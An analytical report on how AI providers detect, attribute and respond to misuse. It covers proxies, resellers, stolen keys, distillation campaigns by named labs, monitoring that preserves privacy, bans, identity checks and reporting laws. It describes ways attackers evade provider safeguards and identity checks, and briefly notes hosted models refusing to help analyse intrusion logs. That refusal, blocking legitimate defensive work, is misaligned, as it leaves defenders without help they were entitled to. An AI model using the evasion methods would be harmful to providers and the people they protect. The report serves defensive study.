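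The victim of an attack still has its own telemetry, but may be unable to tell what kind of model was involved. In July, Hugging Face suggested that its intruder was either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions. OpenAI's records later showed that it was neither. The developer of an open-weight model would have had no such records if someone had run the model privately.

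### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

An attack framework is software that directs a model through an attack. It divides the job into steps, runs hacking tools and passes each step's results to the next. The group GTG-1002 built its own in 2025, and by September 2026 Anthropic had found the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of what these groups had to build.

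A private tool is a good clue to who is behind an attack because few people have it. It becomes a weak clue once anyone can download it, and so does a trace once other attackers copy it.

GTG-50029, a political activist, and GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist, both used public frameworks such as PentAGI. Anthropic found no connection between them, but an investigator who relied on their tools to identify them could have mistaken them for one group.

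Public frameworks may be easier to detect than private ones because defenders can download them, run them against a test system and learn to recognise their standard prompts and the usual order of their steps. This works less well when attackers modify the framework, as some in Anthropic's report did.

The table compares the effects of all six tools:

| Tool | Detection | Attribution | Response |
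|---|---|---|---|
| Residential proxies and throwaway accounts | Hide location and past activity, but not prompts or repeated patterns | Harder, unless users reveal who they are | Attackers can replace banned accounts; blocking an address may affect a household |
| Resellers | Blur patterns within an account, but create patterns of their own | Easy to confuse the relay's operator with its customers | One ban cuts off many customers, including innocent ones |
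| Stolen keys | Blend the attacker's traffic with the owner's | Records point to the owner, who can help correct the mistake | Cancelling a key is quick, but the attacker may have others |
| Zero data retention | Allows checks during the answer, but not later searches of the text | Leaves account records but no prompts to examine | The provider can ban a customer, but has little evidence for judging an appeal |
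| Open-weight models run privately | Leave the developer nothing to inspect; victims keep their telemetry | Depends on evidence from outside the model | The developer cannot ban the user; victims can still block the attack |
| Public attack frameworks | Standard patterns may be easier to recognise | The tool no longer points to one group | A defence against a common framework can work against many attackers |

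### Honest users and what stored data exposes

Some people hide their location because their government monitors them. According to Anthropic, Lakana 360 flagged people who used VPNs or encryption. An Iranian attacker delivered malware to people in Iran through fake pages about tools for getting round censorship. A provider that treated every hidden address as a sign of guilt would also turn away people who need protection from government surveillance.

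Large companies also build relays into ordinary products. sysdesign-wiki describes one in Meta's system for processing messages privately, for example to summarise them. An outside company's relay receives the user's network address but cannot read the request. Meta's gateway then receives the request without the address, so neither company alone can link the request to the user's address.

Businesses object to data retention because their prompts can contain trade secrets or clients' information. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Palantir wanted irrevocable guarantees of zero data retention before offering Anthropic's latest model to its customers. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and the consulting firm Booz Allen barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity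 work on proprietary software.

Stored prompts can leak or be stolen, and courts can demand them. An announcement published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues that the only way to rule this out is not to store prompts. Employees and contractors may also read stored prompts. Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí* reports that outside contractors rate conversations from ChatGPT's consumer service to help improve the model. OpenAI first removes personal details with an automatic filter, but admits that the filter can miss some.

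Security researchers have a particular reason to worry, because their conversations may describe unfixed flaws. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI told researchers with special access to its models that it would train on sessions from their personal accounts, even if they had turned off training. It said the training would also strengthen safeguards against misuse. After objections, it promised a way to opt out. This dispute and the one over contractors concern training, not abuse monitoring, but they show why a promise about one use of stored text may not reassure customers about others.

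Buying access through a reseller is a poor way to protect privacy. Anthropic says SenseTime bought people's Claude conversations that intermediaries had saved. It also believes MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such conversations.

Some security professionals think the objections go too far. In the Global Security Mag article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compares them to early fears about cloud computing and calls logging a fundamental part of security. He advises anyone who can't accept logging to run an open-weight model on their own machines, as his company does for its most sensitive work. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs argues that providers can't build adequate safeguards without logs. But if strict retention rules lead more customers to follow Strand's advice, providers will have less traffic to monitor.

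### Monitoring without giving the provider the text

Anthropic's data retention policy shows how hard it is to protect customers' privacy while detecting attacks. In June 2026, the company began keeping all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this overrode existing zero-data-retention agreements, even for customers who used the models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, according to Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch.

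The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Anthropic's automated systems examine recent traffic for patterns such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons. They send any alarm directly to the customer, whose own staff review it. Anthropic opened a public test version in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

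OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related requests while the customer controls the stored text or the keys to it. When it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. A customer who disagrees can share the text in an appeal. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

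These designs suit stolen keys well, because the owner wants to know about the theft and can check which requests were genuine. They work less well when the customer is the attacker, because an alarm that goes only to the customer would warn the attacker. OpenAI would at least learn the type of risk, but it couldn't read the requests to check whether the alarm was false. If attacks were as rare as in the earlier example, where only 1.8% of alarms were real, a provider that banned customers on such signals alone would wrongly ban many of them. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

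Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says that zero data retention shifts investigation to the customer. A large bank may have staff who can do this, but a small company may not.

Confidential computing could also protect text while the model is using it. The model runs in an isolated part of the hardware that produces a signed statement of what software is running there. A customer's computer can check this statement before sending any data. In November, OpenAI began a closed test of Private Inference, a service based on this idea. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a working prototype on commercially available Intel and Nvidia hardware.

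A provider could run a misuse detector inside the protected area, where it can read the text but staff cannot. Staff could then no longer review doubtful cases in the usual way. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems still to solve. Updates are a problem because defenders need to change their detectors quickly, while customers need to know that each new version still protects their data.

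OpenPCC, the standard described in the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement, would also hide users' identities and remove clues from payments, timing and metadata. A detector inside such a system might still stop a dangerous answer, but the provider would find it very hard to tell whether fifty suspicious requests came from one person or fifty.

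## What can defenders do about an attacker they cannot identify?

Defenders can stop an attack even when a relay or a stolen key hides who is behind it. Hugging Face cut off its intruder's network access a week before it learned that the attacking models belonged to OpenAI. Its engineers closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials as they would for any intruder, even though some hosted models refused to help analyse the logs.

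### Which responses need a name

Technical responses depend mainly on what the attacker did. Legal and political ones depend on who did it.

| Response | What the defender has to know |
|---|---|
| Withhold an answer | The request or answer looks dangerous |
| Slow an account's traffic | Its volume or pattern is unusual |
| Revoke a key | Someone has exposed or misused it |
| Close a flaw | How the attacker got in |
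| Ban linked accounts | The accounts belong to one operation that breaks the rules |
| Sue or prosecute | Which person or organisation is responsible, with evidence a court will accept |
| Impose sanctions | Which person or organisation to put on the list |
| Protest to a government | Which state ordered or tolerated the attack |

According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. An employer knows who its staff are, but a provider that finds 3,500 accounts under invented names cannot tell prosecutors whom to charge.

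Diplomats also need to know who the attacker is. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* describes a cable that asked American diplomats around the world to raise the extraction of US models with their foreign counterparts. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

### How sure a defender has to be

A defender often has partial knowledge, and whether that is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, B the harm that a correct response prevents, and C the harm that a mistaken one causes. Acting is worthwhile when:

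p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

In this invented example, a correct response always prevents 20 units of harm:

| Response | Harm if mistaken | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one answer | 1 | about 5% |
| Suspend an account for a day | 5 | 20% |
| Ban an account | 20 | 50% |
| Publicly accuse a company | 380 | 95% |

Banning accounts and accusing the company behind them depend on different facts. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that 200 accounts are working together to copy a model, but only 40% sure which company runs them. The provider can ban all 200 at once, but it should not accuse the company.

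Anthropic gives attackers labels such as GTG-10007, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". A label lets investigators collect evidence about one operation without knowing who is behind it. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to GTG-10007 and added monitoring to find related activity.

### Bans and replacement accounts

A ban takes effect immediately, but an attacker with spare accounts can soon return. Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts, and the operator of the research platform for virologists returned within days.

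If Anthropic's attributions are right, neither bans nor a public accusation persuaded DeepSeek and Moonshot to stop their distillation campaigns. Anthropic publicly accused both companies, along with MiniMax, in February 2026. It later attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. The campaigns might have been larger without the bans, and Anthropic may also have become better at recognising them.

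Reducing the number of stolen answers may not be enough either. In Anthropic's research, distillation produced significant gains in areas like coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

Anthropic therefore tries to connect proxy accounts to a particular organisation and act against all of its accounts, instead of banning them individually. Suppose an attacker has 5,000 accounts and can open 100 new ones a day. Banning 100 a day leaves the attacker's capacity unchanged, while banning all 5,000 on one day means the attacker needs 50 days to rebuild. Gradual bans also give the attacker a chance to work out which behaviour led to them.

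Waiting, however, gives the attacker time to collect more answers. A campaign that collects 2 million a day would take another 28 million during two weeks spent mapping its accounts. Waiting also loses most of its benefit if investigators miss a second pool of accounts.

Defenders who know which organisation is behind an attack can find accounts that look harmless on their own. In the fake dating app case, Anthropic banned the operator's throwaway accounts and the accounts that the operator's employees held directly.

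### Mistaken bans and appeals

The table compares the number of Anthropic's bans and appeals in late 2024, late 2025 and the first half of 2026. The late 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For late 2025, Anthropic published the number of bans, and the appeal figures come from a blog post that repeats the company's numbers, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

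| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. More aggressive detection could explain this, but so could a more generous review of appeals. The figures cover every kind of ban, including bans for opening an account in an unsupported country.

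In early 2026, Anthropic overturned about 0.4% of its bans. The true error rate could be much higher, because only about 3.5% of bans were appealed. An attacker with a thousand throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, but an honest user may also switch to a competitor instead of appealing. If only one in ten wrongly banned users won an appeal, about 3.7% of the bans would have been mistakes.

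A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, which the company's safeguards staff review. People on individual plans can still export their data after a ban for breaking the usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

A mistaken ban does more damage when it covers a whole organisation. The blog post cites reports that a company can lose access for all its staff at once, and warns that billing and appeals may not keep up with the suspension. Organisation-wide bans are more effective against Alibaba, but a mistaken one could leave hundreds of innocent employees unable to work.

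### Identity checks for suspicious accounts

A provider that is unsure about an account can ask the user to prove who they are. Anthropic's systems can require this when they detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. The company bans accounts that fail the check.

Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual shows a physical photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said in April that the checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse.

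Such a check can let a provider act on a weak suspicion. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to attackers. Banning every flagged account would ban 800 honest users. Suppose the provider checks them instead, and 95% of honest users pass while 90% of attackers fail. Then 40 honest users lose their accounts and 20 attackers keep theirs. These rates are invented, and Anthropic has not published real ones.

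Some attackers can already get past identity checks. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortionist, used bots to open accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces. The bots hid behind residential proxies, used paid services to solve the puzzles meant to stop them, and completed automated identity checks. The attacker saved the verified accounts for later.

The same attacker built copies of verification websites that passed everything a victim entered to the real site. The victim completed a genuine identity check, and the attacker captured the documents and the verified session. A live selfie would not prevent this, because the victim would take it.

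Identity checks also do little against stolen keys, because the real owner can pass the check while the thief keeps using the key. A shell company like the one Anthropic links to MiniMax may pass with a genuine registration number.

Anthropic's identity check requires honest users to hand over sensitive documents. Persona, an outside company, holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use them for training. The check excludes people who have only a digital or expired document, and it may deter people hiding from a government. A user who fails can try again several times, then ask Anthropic's staff to review the case.

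### Risky abilities for verified users only

A provider can also check users before giving them access to dangerous capabilities, instead of waiting for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic may check a user's identity when they try to use certain capabilities, and it does not offer its Mythos models to the general public.

Some evidence suggests that restricting access helps. Anthropic has found distillation attacks by seven Chinese laboratories on its generally available models since February, but none on Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview. GTG-50020 also failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic may have found no attacks on Mythos because few attackers had the opportunity, but the restriction is meant to prevent that opportunity.

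Attackers have responded by seeking access through organisations that already have it. Anthropic reports that some groups now target AI vendors, trusted-user programmes and companies that test models. Each new partner is another place from which attackers could steal access, so defenders need to monitor verified accounts too.

The burden falls mainly on honest people whose work is hard to verify, such as independent security researchers and students. Anthropic publishes figures on appeals against bans, but none for people denied access to a restricted model.

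### Making copied answers less useful

Some measures don't require a defender to judge who is an attacker. For example, a defender can give users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning.

With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic added preserved thinking, which stops new API accounts from changing the messages, tools or standing instructions that come before Claude's earlier reasoning. In a long conversation, a customer's program sends the earlier messages back to Claude with each new request, which gives an attacker a chance to change them. The reasoning is encrypted, but an attacker can get Claude to reveal it by changing the text before it.

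The evidence for such measures is mixed, since several laboratories still managed to extract the full reasoning. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up the answers it had collected. This suggests that the copied answers needed a lot of work, although developers often clean training data anyway.

Anthropic has not published results for preserved thinking. Because it applies to new accounts, attackers may start to prefer older ones, including those they access with stolen keys.

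These defenses also hinder honest users. A summary makes it harder to check how the model reached its answer, and a developer may have a good reason to shorten earlier messages or change the available tools during a conversation. These users have no decision to appeal, because nobody has accused them of anything.

### Sharing indicators before they go stale

A defender who can't identify an attacker can still help others recognise the same attacker. Anthropic published the web domains, a network address and the app packages behind the fake dating apps. It gave Apple and Google more sensitive details privately, including the names the operator used to publish its apps and the methods it used to deceive the companies' app reviewers. It also notified the other AI companies whose models the operation had used.

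Anthropic also receives some of its leads from intelligence partners. In April, the White House said it planned to share intelligence about distillation with American AI companies and develop best practices with them, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

Indicators become less useful as attackers replace the addresses or malware they describe. If an attacker replaces 10% of its network addresses every day, about 48% of a list of them will still be in use after a week, and about 4% after 30 days (0.9³⁰). GTG-20006 rebuilds its malware automatically, which could make a description of that malware obsolete even faster.

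Attackers' network addresses are often published long after they are observed. Anthropic observed the dating operation's address in April and published it in September. A defender can still search old logs for the address, but a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would no longer have those from April.

Descriptions of behaviour, such as the bulk copying of a mailbox, usually last longer but cause more false alarms.

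Publishing an indicator reaches more defenders but also lets the attacker see what to replace. Sharing it privately avoids this but leaves out companies that are not part of the arrangement. A list of indicators may also harm honest users if it includes the address of a commercial VPN or a household. If many companies copy the list, someone they block by mistake may not know where the error began or whom to ask for a correction.

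### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory on distillation. In it, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists the targets as versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok.

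CyberScoop reports that the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies also accused the companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers to save money.

The advisory says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker accusation than saying the government ordered the campaigns.

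China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, calling the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused the United States of double standards. It offered talks but threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also objected that security agencies were intervening in ordinary business to protect private interests, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

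DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer AP's questions. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of use. Chinese developers who release open models invite others to use them, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

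Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the advisory provided no evidence. The Next Web says the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. Such details help providers know what to look for, but outsiders cannot check them without the underlying records. Anthropic's September report supports the accusation against all six companies except StepFun, but the two accounts are not independent if the agencies relied on Anthropic's records.

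The advisory recommended defensive measures but did not itself punish anyone. WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to water utilities, circulated it two days later. Publicly naming companies can provoke retaliation, as the ministry's threat shows. The dispute came shortly before planned talks between the American and Chinese presidents. A provider can ban a group of accounts without risking such retaliation.

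### When a company has to report an attack

New laws in California and New York require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Both states define frontier models as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. According to New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

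The deadlines are short, but few of the attacks on AI systems disclosed so far would start either clock. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
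- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce such behaviour do not count.

Alibaba's campaign copied answers rather than weights, and it injured nobody. Even stealing a model's weights would count under the first definition only if someone died or was hurt.

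The EU's rule covers more. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance, sets more precise limits:

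- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The five-day limit appears to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. While an incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

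A separate rule, Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission (2025) treats it separately in draft guidance. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Suppose a cyberattack in March 2027 is serious enough to fall under all three sets of rules. An alarm arrives on 1 March, but nobody reads it. On 3 March, staff learn enough to believe that an incident has probably occurred and that their model was involved. They confirm it on 10 March.

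| Rule | Clock probably starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 March | 6 March |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 3 March | 8 March |
| California | 3 or 10 March, depending on what "discovering" means | 18 or 25 March |

The unread alarm probably doesn't trigger any of the three reporting deadlines, because they all depend on what the company knows. A company that takes four months to notice an intruder can therefore report on time. New York's wording at least prevents a developer from waiting until it is certain. It might also cover cases where staff read a serious alert and wrongly dismissed it, if the alert contained enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

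None of these rules requires the company to know who the attacker is. The two states ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU code also requires the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, but a company can record that it does not yet have some of the information.

The attacker's identity may matter later, when someone has to decide who is liable. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026), failure to report is a violation, but a large developer may argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

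The reports will do little to warn other companies directly, because California and New York exempt them from public-records laws and will include only anonymised totals in their annual summaries. The authorities may pass individual reports to other government bodies, but a company that wants its competitors to recognise the same attacker still has to share the indicators itself.
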